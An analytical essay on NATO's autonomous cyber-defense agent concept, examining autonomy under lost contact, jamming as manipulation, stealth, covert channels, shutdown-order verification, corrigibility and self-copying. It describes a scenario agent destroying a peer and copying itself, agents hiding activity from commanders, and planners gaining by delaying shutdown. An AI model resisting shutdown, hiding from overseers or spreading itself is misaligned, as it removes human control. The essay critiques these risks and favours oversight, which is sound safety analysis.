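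These are informed judgments, but they don't include timings from an actual attack. The AFCEA article and Hermann also describe networks with staff on duty, which the NATO researchers had largely left to conventional monitoring centers. If approval causes the delay, a commander could approve certain responses in advance without giving the software any wider freedom to plan.

An AI-assisted attack may also need a communications link. If the attacker's model runs in a distant data center, the jamming that separates a vehicle from its command node could also cut the malware off from the model. The malware could then use only the AI it carried aboard, and would compete with the agent for the same limited memory and processing power. Théron and Kott, however, expect malware that finds its own targets and devises its own attacks once planted. A very fast attack could therefore occur during a complete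 loss of contact, but evidence from connected networks is a poor guide to how often this would happen.

### Too few specialists

De Lucia and colleagues base their case for autonomy partly on the growing number of connected devices. They cite an estimate that connected consumer devices grew from 2 billion in 2006 to 15 billion in 2015 and would reach 200 billion by 2020, and suggest that military devices may multiply in the same way. The estimate requires annual growth to jump from about 25 percent to about 68 percent after 2015, and it doesn't count military devices. But the case for autonomy holds without the forecast, because a force that sends out dozens of small robots will not have a cyber specialist for each one.

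But a shortage of specialists is a better reason to automate routine work than to keep people out of difficult cases. Hermann would automate 75 to 80 percent of a defensive operator's daily work, and expects to need at least as many people as now for the rest. One remote specialist could supervise many platforms if most of them rarely needed human input.

Central defense is therefore weaker than it looks in peacetime, but it doesn't always fail. The 2019 report calls it "often infeasible", and Kott wants to keep it alongside the agent. A competent remote center would be more capable than the agent, and the platform would need it against malware the agent couldn't handle. The agent would cover for the center when it can't respond in time. Kott asks for a clear protocol for passing responsibility back and forth, because without one an agent might, for instance, delete a file that specialists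 had just restored.

Contact can also be lost inside a vehicle. In a centralized layout, one master agent makes the decisions, and its clients may be simple scripts that send data and execute commands. If malware cuts the vehicle's internal network, those scripts lose contact with the master agent and can't make decisions themselves. In a distributed layout, each agent can keep protecting its own part of the vehicle, but coordination is harder. The 2019 report describes both layouts, and the risk of losing contact is a reason to prefer the distributed one.

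Even if the claims about links, speed and staff are all true, the case for letting an agent act alone also depends on whether it would do better than the other options. The group usually argues that any drawbacks must be weighed against the death and destruction the enemy could cause if there were no agent, but this assumes that the alternative is no defense at all. Thomas and Drašar, however, consider it debatable whether an autonomous agent would justify the extra training, new procedures and certification where links are unreliable and a system needs stable communications to decide quickly, or must decide accurately under all conditions.

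### Fixed responses, trained crews and isolation

Fixed responses can handle some of the group's own examples. De Lucia and colleagues describe a robotic vehicle that collects images for soldiers on foot. When one of its software modules tries to connect to a website associated with malware, the agent blocks the traffic. A rule that blocks a list of known bad websites could do the same. It would be quick, and engineers could test it thoroughly, but it would miss any site that wasn't on the list. An enemy who learned the rule could also avoid it or trigger it on purpose.

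Another fixed response is a fail-safe mode, in which the machine falls back to a state its designers consider safe. Kott allows for this in exceptional cases. An aircraft in flight or a vehicle under fire may have no obvious safe state, unlike a parked truck. The 2019 report leaves when and how to use a fail-safe to later research.

The group rather quickly dismisses the idea of relying on the crew. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* supports the dismissal, arguing that soldiers are too busy with life-and-death tasks. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) holds that people can do this work only if they are trained, prepared and motivated for it. This is a strong objection to asking a vehicle crew to hunt for malware, but it is weaker for a large ship, which has room for a specialist, and weaker still if the crew only has to approve a decision. A driver may know nothing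 about malware but knows whether the vehicle needs its radio in the next minute, which the agent may not know. The group's requirements allow for a local human controller, so having the crew approve decisions would fit the design on any platform with a crew.

The remaining option is to isolate the infected machine until contact returns, which works best on a platform with a spare. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* describes a recovery in which defenders isolate the compromise, bring in redundant computers, clean the affected equipment, reinstall its software and restore data from backups. *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), which reports on another NATO workshop, recommends building in spare capacity and a secure way to switch to it. A vehicle with two navigation computers loses little when one is isolated, but isolating its only navigation computer may cause the harm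 the attacker intended.

These measures reduce how much freedom the local software needs, but software on board still has to decide when to isolate a machine or apply a rule. A designer could use fixed rules for the fastest threats, isolate machines that have a spare, and require the crew's approval where there is a crew. The software would then plan without supervision only during long outages and against unfamiliar attacks.

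### Twenty-eight seconds in the life of an agent

The group's most detailed description of an agent acting alone is an appendix called "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", which reprints parts of the paper by De Lucia and colleagues. In it, three agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each defend one device, such as an Android phone, under a single command node. The enemy has deployed the malware Red-35 against Blue-17's device.

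| Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 monitors network traffic and scans logs |
| 0.1 | Red-35 infiltrates the device, and Blue-17 does not notice |
| 0.2 | Red-35 begins operating, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | With no reply from the node, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both peers receive the question |
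| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting and chooses another course of action |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23, and Blue-17 finds its signature invalid |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 puts a copy of itself on Blue-23's device |

De Lucia and colleagues state that the times only illustrate the flow of events and don't represent the speed of any real hardware or software. The proportions still indicate what problem they had in mind. Blue-17 detects Red-35 and takes its first action against it 11.8 seconds later, having spent 9.78 of those seconds, or 83 percent, waiting for replies. This would be a bad way to respond to an attack in which every second counted, so the story supports autonomy mainly because nobody answers.

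Even over a good link, a person would have struggled to answer in time. The node has 2.78 seconds to reply before Blue-17 turns to its peers, which is too short for an analyst to read a technical question and decide. Only an automated node could reliably do so, which means an agent with this time-out would in practice act without human approval.

The scenario is also inconsistent about confidence. De Lucia and colleagues call Blue-17 fully autonomous because no human intervenes at any point, and write that it must therefore be highly confident in both its detection and its response. Yet they also write that Blue-17 moves the malware, Red-35, into a honeypot to observe it because Blue-17 is not confident in its detection. By their definition, a semi-autonomous agent should defer to a person when its confidence is low to moderate. Blue-17 tries to defer, first to the node and then to its peers,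 and becomes fully autonomous only when nobody replies.

Blue-17's first action is cautious, because the agent can undo a redirection that turns out to be wrong. Its final steps are much bolder. An invalid signature doesn't by itself prove that malware controls Blue-23, and elsewhere the 2019 report confines destructive actions to the agent's own computer. A longer time-out would not have helped, because the episode contains only one reply, which Blue-17 rejects.

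### How long should an agent wait?

A calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the detected activity is real malware, which does 1 unit of damage per second until the agent acts. If the activity is harmless, acting against it does 20 units of damage, because the agent cuts off something the soldiers need. The expected damage from acting at once is 0.4 × 20 = 8 units.

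Waiting 10 seconds adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 units of expected damage. If a correct reply then arrives, there is no further damage. If none arrives, the agent acts anyway and faces the same 8 units as before. With *r* as the probability of a reply, the total is 6 + (1 − *r*) × 8. Waiting is better only if *r* is above 75 percent. For a 3-second wait, the expected damage from waiting falls to 1.8 units and the threshold to about 23 percent.

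The answer changes if the agent's action is easy to undo. If wrongly redirecting some traffic loses only 5 units, acting at once has an expected loss of 2, and a 10-second wait would always lose more than it could save. On these numbers, Blue-17 should have redirected Red-35's traffic immediately and asked for instructions afterwards. An action that would do great harm if it were wrong, such as erasing the battle management system, justifies a much longer wait, but only if there is a reasonable chance of a reply.

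### Jamming as a way to control the agent

If the agent can decide for itself when it gets no reply, an enemy who can block replies can choose when that happens. The enemy might plant misleading evidence, such as a harmless change to a system file, and jam the link just as the vehicle enters combat. The agent contacts the command node, receives no answer and isolates the battle management system. An enemy who can predict this response can put that system out of action without taking it over or defeating the agent.

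One reply is that the enemy already has this power over central defense. A vehicle that depends on a remote center loses its protection whenever the enemy jams the link, so a local agent is an improvement. This argument is convincing when the malware is real, but much less so when the evidence is false, because the altered file would not have stopped a vehicle without an agent from fighting.

Having more than one path to the command node would make the attack harder, because the enemy would have to block all of them at once. *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* recommends alternate communications paths for reporting what monitoring has found. But extra transmitters don't help a vehicle that its own side has ordered to keep radio silence.

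The agent could also treat the jamming as evidence of an attack, but in combat that evidence is weak. Suppose that links in battle fail 50 percent of the time without a malware attack and 90 percent of the time during one. An agent that was 60 percent sure of an attack would become about 73 percent sure after losing contact, and even that increase would help an enemy who was trying to provoke it.

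The most useful protection is to ensure that losing contact never gives the agent more authority. The 2019 report already requires the agent to follow rules of engagement, and commanders could write a shorter list of permitted actions for periods without contact. The agent might redirect traffic or isolate a computer that has a working spare, but wait for a reply before doing anything it couldn't reverse. This would make it less effective against real malware in a long outage, a serious drawback if the malware is about to disable the vehicle. But the enemy would gain much less from jamming the link, which is especially important because jamming would also block a remote order to stop the agent.

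Learning could undo this protection. De Lucia and colleagues say it would be undesirable for Blue-17 to learn that requests to the command node are generally fruitless. An enemy could teach it this by repeatedly jamming the link. In the calculation above, the agent's estimate of *r* would fall after each failed request until waiting never seemed worthwhile, and it might then stop asking even when the link was working. Designers could prevent this by making the duty to ask a fixed rule that the learning function cannot change.

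## Hiding from enemy malware

Kott and colleagues expect enemy malware to try to find and destroy the agent if it has information that one is probably on the computer. They therefore require stealth, the agent's ability to minimize the probability that enemy malware will detect and observe its presence and activity. The agent's response if malware does find it falls under self-preservation.

The group published its architecture and wants many nations to use it, so an enemy can assume that a NATO vehicle may carry an agent. The agent could still hide which computer it is on, what it has noticed and what it is about to do. Its activity is harder to hide than its presence. In the laager example, the agent's warning causes the vehicle management system to start diagnostics, and the malware attacks once it notices them, without needing to find the agent.

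### Hidden from whom?

The stealth requirement mentions only enemy malware, but designers also need to consider friendly security software and human commanders. A seminar abstract from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, models cyber deception as a game in which each player chooses which information to hide from which other players. An AICA would have to be similarly selective, which is difficult because a technique that hides it from malware may also hide it from friendly software and commanders.

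Kott and colleagues want the agent to work with any antivirus software already on a device to quarantine or delete infected files, and they don't require it to hide from friendly defenses. But a program that has administrator privileges, conceals itself and sends disguised messages looks a lot like malware. Antivirus software with no record of the agent, or another nation's AICA, might treat it as hostile and try to remove it. Registering the agent with the antivirus software would prevent this, but De Lucia and colleagues warn that malware can disable or deceive such software. If malware took control of the antivirus software, the registration might then be used to locate the agent.

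The requirements rule out hiding from commanders, because the agent must report, on request, the data a controller needs to judge its trustworthiness. The agent can still keep radio silence if it hands over its full record afterwards. A commander can't check for omissions until the record arrives, and might not be able to detect them even then.

### Placing the agent outside the operating system

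An ordinary security program gets its list of files and running programs from the operating system. Malware that controls the operating system can falsify that list or shut the program down. De Lucia and colleagues, whose paper Kott and colleagues reprint in part, would therefore separate the agent from the protected operating system at the hardware level. The agent could then inspect files and memory from outside the operating system, where malware could not alter what it sees. A sensor elsewhere on the network would also be outside, but it couldn't see the file system, so they conclude that the agent must be on the same physical device.

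The report's chapter on sensing seems to assume that the agent runs inside the operating system. According to the chapter, an agent can almost never read a sensor without leaving a trace, because it has to make a system call (a request to the operating system) that malware may intercept. The chapter therefore proposes that a stealthy agent read its sensors only on demand. An agent outside the operating system would not have to make these calls and could monitor continuously, as Blue-17 does in the 28-second story. The architecture doesn't specify where the agent runs, although this determines how much it can observe while hidden.

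De Lucia and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that malware would be unable to detect an outside agent's presence "or any of its actions". Malware might not see the agent, but it could notice a missing file, a closed connection, or a processor slowed by the agent's use of it. They also want the agent to run in a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Ordinary containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a container alone would not provide the separation they ask for.

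AGENTX, the "Hello, World" design, works from the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, so it is outside the servers it protects. But it plants dummy files and quarantines real ones through small programs installed inside each server, where malware could find them. Observing a computer from outside is probably easier than repairing it from outside.

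### Covert communication

Messages can expose agents that are otherwise hidden. Encryption hides a message's contents but not the fact that it was sent, so Kott and colleagues also want the channels between agents to be as covert as feasible. In one of their cases, an agent detects a compromised component and opens a covert channel to the agents it still trusts. It warns them not to rely on data from that component or send it anything sensitive. The agents then agree on a recovery plan and on which fake services to show the intruder.

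In the 28-second story, Blue-17 splits an encrypted message into small pieces, blends them into ordinary traffic and sends them to the command node by different routes. The node's address also changes according to a rule that all the agents know. This makes the node harder to find, but only while every agent is secure. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has probably compromised Blue-23, which would also have known the rule.

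Blending works only where there is enough varied traffic to hide in. The group counts on predictable operation to help an agent spot an intruder. That predictability would equally help malware spot an agent's unusual traffic, and the malware in the laager begins by recording what passes over the bus. Under radio silence, there is no outgoing radio traffic to blend into.

An agent can also choose to hide from other agents' searches, and the command node can force agents to hide during a severe attack. This would stop a compromised agent from listing its neighbors. But agents are most likely to need help during a severe attack, and Kott and colleagues don't explain how agents that have hidden from each other would resume contact.

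### Decoys and deception

Stealth means concealing something real, which is how the textbook chapter *Defensive Camouflage* defines camouflage. A decoy, such as a fake password file, shows the enemy something false. The group wants its agents to use both, but they can work against each other. A decoy is useful only if malware detects it, but if the malware recognizes it as a decoy, that is good evidence that a defender is nearby.

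Two appendices to the 2019 report describe decoy systems that had been partly built. Fabio De Gaspari and Luigi Mancini present AHEAD, which places a set of decoy tools, called a Pot, on working computers instead of on separate bait machines. The Pot offers fake services next to the real ones and logs every interaction with them. A central controller is meant to learn from the logs, decide whether an attack is under way, and reconfigure the Pot to keep the intruder interacting for as long as possible. A container and strict access rules limit the damage if malware takes over the Pot. The container also makes the decoys appear to run in the same environment as the real services, which should make it harder for malware to tell them apart.

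In 2019 the Pot was a prototype, and the controller, which would make the decisions, was still in development. AHEAD is also weak evidence about stealth. De Gaspari and Mancini match each AICA function to a part of AHEAD, and for "stealth and security" they list a component for attestation, which checks whether software has been altered. Attestation could expose tampering with the Pot but would not hide the Pot.

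Markus Kont and Alex Poylisher, in their part of the Prague workshop summary by Kott and colleagues, suggest that decoys could work even inside a single computer, using a simple module added to the core of its operating system. This would suit a small platform but would put part of the defense back where malware can look for it.

### Using malware to deceive its owner

The other system, by Jinpeng Wei, Ehab Al-Shaer and Mohammed Noraden Alsaleh, treats captured malware as a channel to the attacker. If the malware steals passwords for a file server, for instance, the defender can let it steal a fake one and wait for the attacker at a decoy server. The system has four components:

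1. A detector identifies a malicious program.
2. An analyzer works out how the program's behavior depends on what it finds on the computer.
3. A planner selects a "playbook", a prepared set of deceptive steps.
4. An actuator builds the false environment and restarts the malware in it.

The analyzer uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with placeholders instead of actual values. When the program reaches a decision that depends on a placeholder, the analyzer follows every branch. The implementation covers about 130 functions through which malware interacts with a computer, and produces a graph of the program's possible behavior. The designers then use four criteria to select which features of the computer to falsify:

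- **Goal dependency:** The feature must affect whether the attacker reaches the goal. For a password thief, the stored password matters and the screen resolution probably doesn't.
- **Resilience:** The deception must work on every path to the goal. If the malware looks for passwords in two places, one fake entry isn't enough.
- **Consistency:** The false features must fit together. A saved password for a program that isn't installed would give the trick away.
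- **Cost-effectiveness:** The defender should choose the set that achieves this at the lowest cost.

The analyzer first applies goal dependency by discarding irrelevant paths. The planner then treats the other three criteria as an optimization problem. In a hypothetical example, the malware has two paths to its goal. Falsifying feature A costs 2 units and covers one path, B costs 3 and covers the other, and C costs 4 and covers both. C alone costs less than A and B together, but if the defender must also falsify D, at a cost of 2, to keep C believable, the total rises to 6. The planner should therefore choose A and B, which cost 5.

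The prototype did much less than the full design. Its detector compared file hashes with those of known malware, so it would have missed anything new. The analyzer recorded which files and settings the malware accessed, and recognized where the file-transfer program WinSCP stores saved passwords. The planner had one playbook for that case. Its scripts installed WinSCP, saved passwords for decoy accounts and set up a decoy server, and the actuator then ran the malware. Everything ran in virtual machines on one computer. Wei and colleagues don't report using the optimization step in the prototype or testing it on a human attacker. The prototype therefore shows that the components can be connected, but not that the deception works.

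The approach also seems poorly suited to a vehicle that has lost contact, and better suited to a base or a data center. The attacker can't act on a fake password if jamming or radio silence prevents the malware from sending it. The false environment may also need its own virtual machine, and memory on the vehicle is scarce.

Imitation also raises a legal problem that staying out of sight does not. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese argue that a learning agent could discover by itself that attackers tend to spare systems that appear to belong to the Red Cross. If its goal were to reduce successful attacks, it might then disguise a military network as a Red Cross one. International humanitarian law forbids this even if no one intended it or was deceived by it. Posing as an ordinary civilian network purely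 for defense seems to be permissible. Kwik and Wiese give no case of an agent doing either, but the reward formula for AGENTX would encourage such a disguise if the agent had the means, because the reward rises when attacks on the real servers fall, whatever the reason. Kwik and Wiese suggest additional training on which identities an agent must never imitate, though a fixed prohibition in the rules of engagement would be easier to check.

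### Conflicts between stealth and the agent's other duties

An agent that analyzes more data needs more memory and processing power, which makes it easier to detect. One research challenge Kott and colleagues list is fitting analysis tools and planning methods into an agent that must stay small and stealthy. The agent could stay smaller by downloading its world model instead of computing it on board, but the download would create traffic. Blakely and colleagues built the first prototype from several containers and concluded that running them all at once would probably burden low-power hosts such as drones. Malware that monitored the processor might detect such a load even if it could not identify the cause.

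A chapter in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023), a guide edited by Kott, recommends a minimalist approach to AI agents for front-line units because computing power and connections are so limited there. A minimal agent would also be easier to hide, but it would have less capacity for the planning and learning that are supposed to make an AICA better than a set of fixed rules.

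Collaboration also raises the risk of detection. In the same guide, *Collaboration and Negotiation* (Chatterjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) says that stealthy agents should communicate only as much as they need to. As an invented example, suppose that malware has a 1 percent chance of detecting any one message, independently of the others. If an agent makes 20 decisions and sends one message for each, the malware has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of detecting at least one. If a society of specialized agents exchanges five messages for each of the same 20 decisions, the chance rises to about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Stealth is therefore another reason to prefer complete agents that mostly work alone, though each would be larger than a specialist.

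Covert messages can also confuse friendly monitors. Malware uses disguised traffic to contact its controllers, so defenders look for it. If they detect the agent's messages, they may raise a false alarm or block the messages. If they make an exception for such traffic, malware can try to imitate it. The monitors could store a secret key that identifies genuine messages, but then an enemy who captured one monitor could use the key to find the agents. The group leaves open whether agents should have a directory of one another, which would create the same risk.

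Auditors need a complete record of what the agent observed and did, but malware could find that record. De Lucia and colleagues propose disguising the stored information, splitting it into fragments and spreading these over many devices, so that an enemy who captures a few devices can't reconstruct the whole record. Investigators, however, would also have to collect the fragments, from devices that may be damaged, lost or out of contact. De Lucia and colleagues would have agents upload their data to a central repository once they return to where power and bandwidth are less limited. That would permit an audit after the mission if enough fragments survived, but a commander deciding during the mission whether to trust the agent would have less information.

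### Stealth as an unsolved problem

Kott and colleagues list several open research problems: the technologies, processes and rules for stealth, covert channels, and how stealth and security affect each other. Their roadmap leaves stealth to its third phase, after about five years of other work. This seems late, because stealth depends on where the agent runs, how large it is and how often it communicates, all of which developers would have to decide earlier. The third phase ends when several agents together resolve a compromise that none could handle alone, which they could do without being stealthy.

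In the 2023 guide, the chapter *Strategic Cyber Camouflage* (Kiekintveld, Laszka and colleagues, 2023) describes hiding or falsifying what an adversary can observe, including about the agent itself, as one of an AICA's most fundamental tasks. Two of its three detailed models use game theory, one to place decoys or alter signals and the other to change the features of real and fake objects so that attackers confuse them. The third uses machine learning to produce convincing fakes in large numbers. Like the planner Wei and colleagues designed, these models help a defender choose what to falsify, but they seem to deal mainly with disguising the network rather than the agent. The chapter concludes that agents using such strategies need more assessment in realistic environments.

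Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026) write in *Beyond Guesswork* that generative AI is making it faster to create convincing traps, while basic methods for measuring whether deception works remain underdeveloped. A useful test for an AICA would run malware that actively searches for the agent and measure how often and how quickly the malware finds it, first while the agent only observes and then after it has begun to act.

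## Self-preservation and copying to other machines

If malware finds an AICA despite its concealment, the agent must survive. Kott and colleagues call this self-preservation, by which they mean only protection against malware. Their requirements do not entitle the agent to resist its own side, and a controller should be able to update the agent's software.

An attacker gains more by taking over the agent than by removing it, because the agent has administrator privileges, information about the weaknesses of the systems it protects, and keys that other agents accept. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* has the same worry about the service's own AI agents: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

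The architecture gives the agent few means of protecting itself. The agent can detect changes to itself by comparing itself with its description in its world model, but malware that has altered the agent could also alter the description or the comparison. If the agent finds a threat to its own security, it should at least warn other agents, the command node or a person. Kott and colleagues list components called "self-assurance" and "stealth and security", but state that this release does not describe how the agent monitors and manages its own security.

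The simplest way to protect an agent may be to keep a spare. In the centralized layout, client agents can be full replicas of the master agent, ready to be activated when needed. If technicians install a replica at base, the vehicle has a second agent and nothing needs to be copied in the field. However, the replica would share the first agent's flaws, so an exploit that disabled one might disable the other. It would also lack the first agent's recent memory unless the two had been kept synchronized, which generates network traffic.

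### A shutdown order the agent can't verify

An enemy would want to switch the agent off, so the agent has to check where a shutdown order comes from. The command node signs the order by computing a code from it with a secret key, and the agent checks the code with the matching public key. A sequence number lets the agent reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. Both checks work under radio silence.

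The check can fail even when the order is genuine. Interference may have garbled the message, the node may have changed its key while the vehicle was out of contact, or malware may have damaged the part of the agent that checks orders. The agent must then decide whether to obey an order it cannot verify.

Let *q* be the probability that the order is genuine, *F* the damage from obeying a forgery, and *G* the damage from refusing a genuine order. Obeying is better when *q* × *G* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, or when *q* is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *G*). If malware left unopposed would do 30 units of damage (*F*) and an unwanted agent would do 10 (*G*), the agent should obey only if *q* is above 75 percent. But if the commander sent the order because the agent is wrecking the vehicle's software, *G* might be 90, and the threshold would fall to 25 percent.

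The agent is badly placed to estimate *G*, because if it knew that it was wrecking the software, it could stop without being ordered to. Its designers should therefore decide in advance how it responds to an order that fails the check. If the order is for a software update, the agent should ignore it, because a forged update would give the enemy control of the agent. If the order is for a shutdown, a reasonable compromise is to suspend actions the agent can't reverse, continue with those it can, and ask for confirmation by another route. An enemy could still trigger this partial pause with a meaningless message, but would gain much less than from a full shutdown.

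Refusing an order because it may be forged is different from refusing it because staying switched on serves the agent's goals. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable goal-seeking system will tend to protect itself whatever its goal is, because it can't achieve much once switched off. The combat example shows how this could happen without any wish to survive. With its invented values, doing nothing scored 0.42 and shutting down radio Y scored 0.55. Switching the agent off has the same result as doing nothing, so a planner that could delay the order long enough to shut down the radio would gain 0.13.

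An AICA that picks from a fixed repertoire is less exposed to this problem, because its designers can leave out "ignore an order" and handle shutdown in separate code that the planner can't influence. But if a shutdown order would arrive over Radio Y, the planner would still make the agent unreachable as a side effect of turning that radio off because of the malware.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. One candidate compensates the agent for what it expects to lose by shutting down. In the combat example, it would add 0.13 to the value of being switched off, so that both outcomes score 0.55. The agent then has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, and might let its link to the command node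 fail. None of the proposals they examined met all their conditions, one of which was that any new agent the first one creates should also obey the button. That condition matters a good deal for a program that can copy itself. Researchers have since observed some language models obstructing their own shutdown in artificial tests, though this is weak evidence about an agent with a fixed repertoire.

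### Attestation and reputation

Agents also have to decide whether to believe one another. In an appendix on security and trust, Kott and colleagues address this with a hardware root of trust, remote attestation, reputation scores and random key sharing.

A *hardware root of trust* is a chip or protected circuit whose code and keys ordinary software can't change. *Remote attestation* relies on it to prove to another machine that a computer's software is unaltered. A typical version works like this:

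1. At start-up, the protected code computes a hash of the next program before running it, and records the hash in the chip. That program does the same for the one after it.
2. Another agent sends a random number as a challenge.
3. The chip signs the recorded hashes together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The other agent checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. The random number proves that the answer is not an old recording.

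The hashes describe what the computer loaded at start-up. If malware alters a program in memory an hour later, the chip still reports the original hash. This is a serious weakness for an agent that should stay on the platform continuously, since the last start-up may have been days ago. Repeating the measurement at intervals helps, but a check every 60 seconds would have only about a one-in-three chance of catching malware that stays for 20 seconds.

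Attestation is also harder when an agent learns during a mission, because its data changes legitimately and another agent has no approved hash to compare it with. Attestation could still check the program code, but it would not reveal that an enemy had taught the agent to regard a hostile process as friendly.

Reputation scores could catch some of what attestation misses, because they depend on how an agent behaves. A common method divides the number of good reports plus 1 by the total number of reports plus 2. An agent with 98 good reports and no bad ones scores 99 ÷ 100 = 0.99. If malware then takes it over and sends ten false reports, the score drops only to 99 ÷ 110 = 0.90. Malware that waits can therefore exploit the trust the agent earned earlier. Giving recent reports more weight would lower the score faster, but an enemy could then ruin a healthy agent's reputation with a few forged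 messages. On a vehicle with three agents, two compromised ones could also outvote the third.

### Random key sharing

Two agents that share a secret key can authenticate each other's messages without the command node, using codes much shorter than digital signatures. The shorter length matters on older equipment such as MIL-STD-1553, one of the data buses that Kott and colleagues expect agents to monitor. It carries at most 64 bytes of data per message, and one widely used type of signature would fill all 64.

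The difficulty lies in distributing the keys. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, an agent with a separate key for every other agent would have to store 999. Random key sharing reduces this number. Before the mission, an authority creates a pool of *S* keys and gives each agent *m* of them at random. When two agents meet, they look for a key they have in common. The probability that they find one is:

p = 1 − C(S − m, m) ÷ C(S, m)

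Here C(S, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* keys from *S*. The first agent holds *m* keys, which leaves *S* − *m* that it doesn't hold. The fraction is the chance that all of the second agent's keys are among those, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the two agents share at least one key.

With a pool of 10,000 keys and 100 keys per agent, the fraction is about 0.36 and *p* is about 64 percent. Although each agent holds only 1 percent of the pool, *p* is this high because each of the second agent's 100 keys has a 1 percent chance of matching one of the first agent's. With 200 keys per agent, *p* rises to about 98 percent. The drawback is that each captured agent reveals more keys. An enemy who captured ten agents would know about 10 percent of the pool with 100 keys per agent, and about 18 percent with 200.

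The scheme suits a large network, where two agents without a common key can pass messages through a third, but it is a poor fit for the laager vehicle. With three agents holding 100 keys each, there is only about a 70 percent chance that all three can communicate, either directly or through one another. A technician could instead give each pair its own key, which takes three keys in all.

A shared key also identifies the sender less precisely than a signature does. If each of 1,000 agents holds 100 keys from a pool of 10,000, about ten agents hold any given key. A correct code therefore shows that the sender is one of those ten, or an enemy who has captured one of them.

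### What a bad signature proves

In the 28-second story, an invalid signature is enough for Blue-17 to conclude that malware controls Blue-23, destroy Blue-23's software and copy itself to the device. That inference is weak, because malware in control of Blue-23 could probably sign correctly with the device's real key. An outsider who lacks the key, or a fault, would explain the bad signature at least as well.

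The invented figures below show how much this matters. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Situation | Chance before the reply | Chance of a bad signature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware controls Blue-23 | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Blue-23 is healthy, and an outsider forges the reply | 5% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Blue-23 is healthy, and nobody forges the reply | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |

Bad signatures occur 7.8 percent of the time, and malware controls Blue-23 in 1.0 of those 7.8, so the chance that Blue-23 is compromised given a bad signature is about 13 percent. With better hardware, the chip would release the key only to approved software and malware could never sign correctly. Malware would then produce a bad signature 100 percent of the time instead of the 20 percent in the table, and the chance would rise to about 42 percent, which is still too low to justify destroying a peer.

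An enemy who knew Blue-17's rule could easily exploit it by jamming Blue-23's real reply and sending a fake one with a random signature. The enemy would not need a stolen key, because the attack depends on the signature being invalid. If every agent followed the same rule, the enemy could use one healthy agent after another to destroy its neighbors.

Blue-17 should discard the reply, ask Blue-23 for a fresh attestation and try to reach it by another route. If doubts remain, it can stop accepting Blue-23's data, a step it can later reverse. Harsher action should require independent evidence, such as hostile traffic shown to come from Blue-23's device.

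The copying is just as hard to justify. If Blue-23 was healthy, its device already had a working defender, which Blue-17 removed. If malware did control the device, Blue-17 put its own code and keys where the malware could access them, unless it first removed every trace of the infection. It left 0.3 seconds for that between starting to quarantine or destroy the software and making the copy.

### When the agent may copy itself

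Kott and colleagues assume that an agent normally stays on the computer where a person or an authorized process installed it, although their report's abstract describes the agents as mobile. An agent may move or copy itself only under exceptional conditions of military necessity, which they don't specify, and only between friendly computers on a friendly network.

Other cases would justify copying an agent better than the one in the story. During a mission, a crew might replace a damaged computer with a new one that has no agent. Or the computer hosting the last working agent might be failing, so that only a transfer would save the agent's record of the attack. In both cases, a person could confirm the need without knowing anything about malware.

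Moving and copying carry different risks because only copying increases the number of agents. If an agent copied itself once a minute and every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 agents after ten minutes, given enough computers to hold them. A designer could prevent this by not allowing copies to copy themselves.

Copying also weakens the rule that confines an agent's destructive actions to its own computer. Once an agent has copied itself to a second computer, the rule allows the copy to delete software there too. To limit the copies as a group, commanders would have to name the computers on which destructive action is allowed.

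The ability to copy itself also creates a security risk, even if the agent never uses it. Any computer that accepts copies must give agents a way to install software with administrator privileges, and malware that took over one agent could use it to reach the other computers. In the laager, the malware had to probe for open ports and find an exploit before it could move, but a copying mechanism might let it skip those steps.

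### The dispute over "good viruses"

Researchers were arguing about helpful self-copying programs long before the AICA. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev (1994) collected technical, legal and psychological objections in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*. Igor Muttik (2008) of the security company McAfee returned to the subject in *Good Viruses: Evaluating the Risks*. Kott and colleagues cite Muttik and state that his criticisms "do not apply here", without discussing them individually. They argue that only the military would use the agent and that it is not a virus, because it spreads only under explicit conditions to authorized and cooperative computers. They also repeat their argument that an agent might prevent death and destruction.

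Readers can test the claim point by point using Bontchev's list. Bontchev did not write the answers in the right-hand column, which are an assessment of the AICA.

| Bontchev's objection | Does military use on friendly computers answer it? |
|---|---|
| The program changes data without permission | Largely, since the owner can consent; allies would need an agreement before copies crossed between nations |
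| Nobody is clearly responsible for damage | Partly, because there is a chain of command |
| The author loses control of the copies | No; recalling them is harder when links fail |
| A bug spreads with the program | No; a faulty copy could reach other computers before anyone could repair it |
| Copies waste memory and processing power | No; both are scarcer on a vehicle than in an office |
| The program may not suit every computer | No; platforms mix old and new equipment |
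| Security software can't easily tell it from malware | No; stealth makes this harder |
| Others could misuse it | No; an enemy has a strong motive to capture and alter a copy |
| An ordinary program could do the same job | Only where nobody could install one in time |

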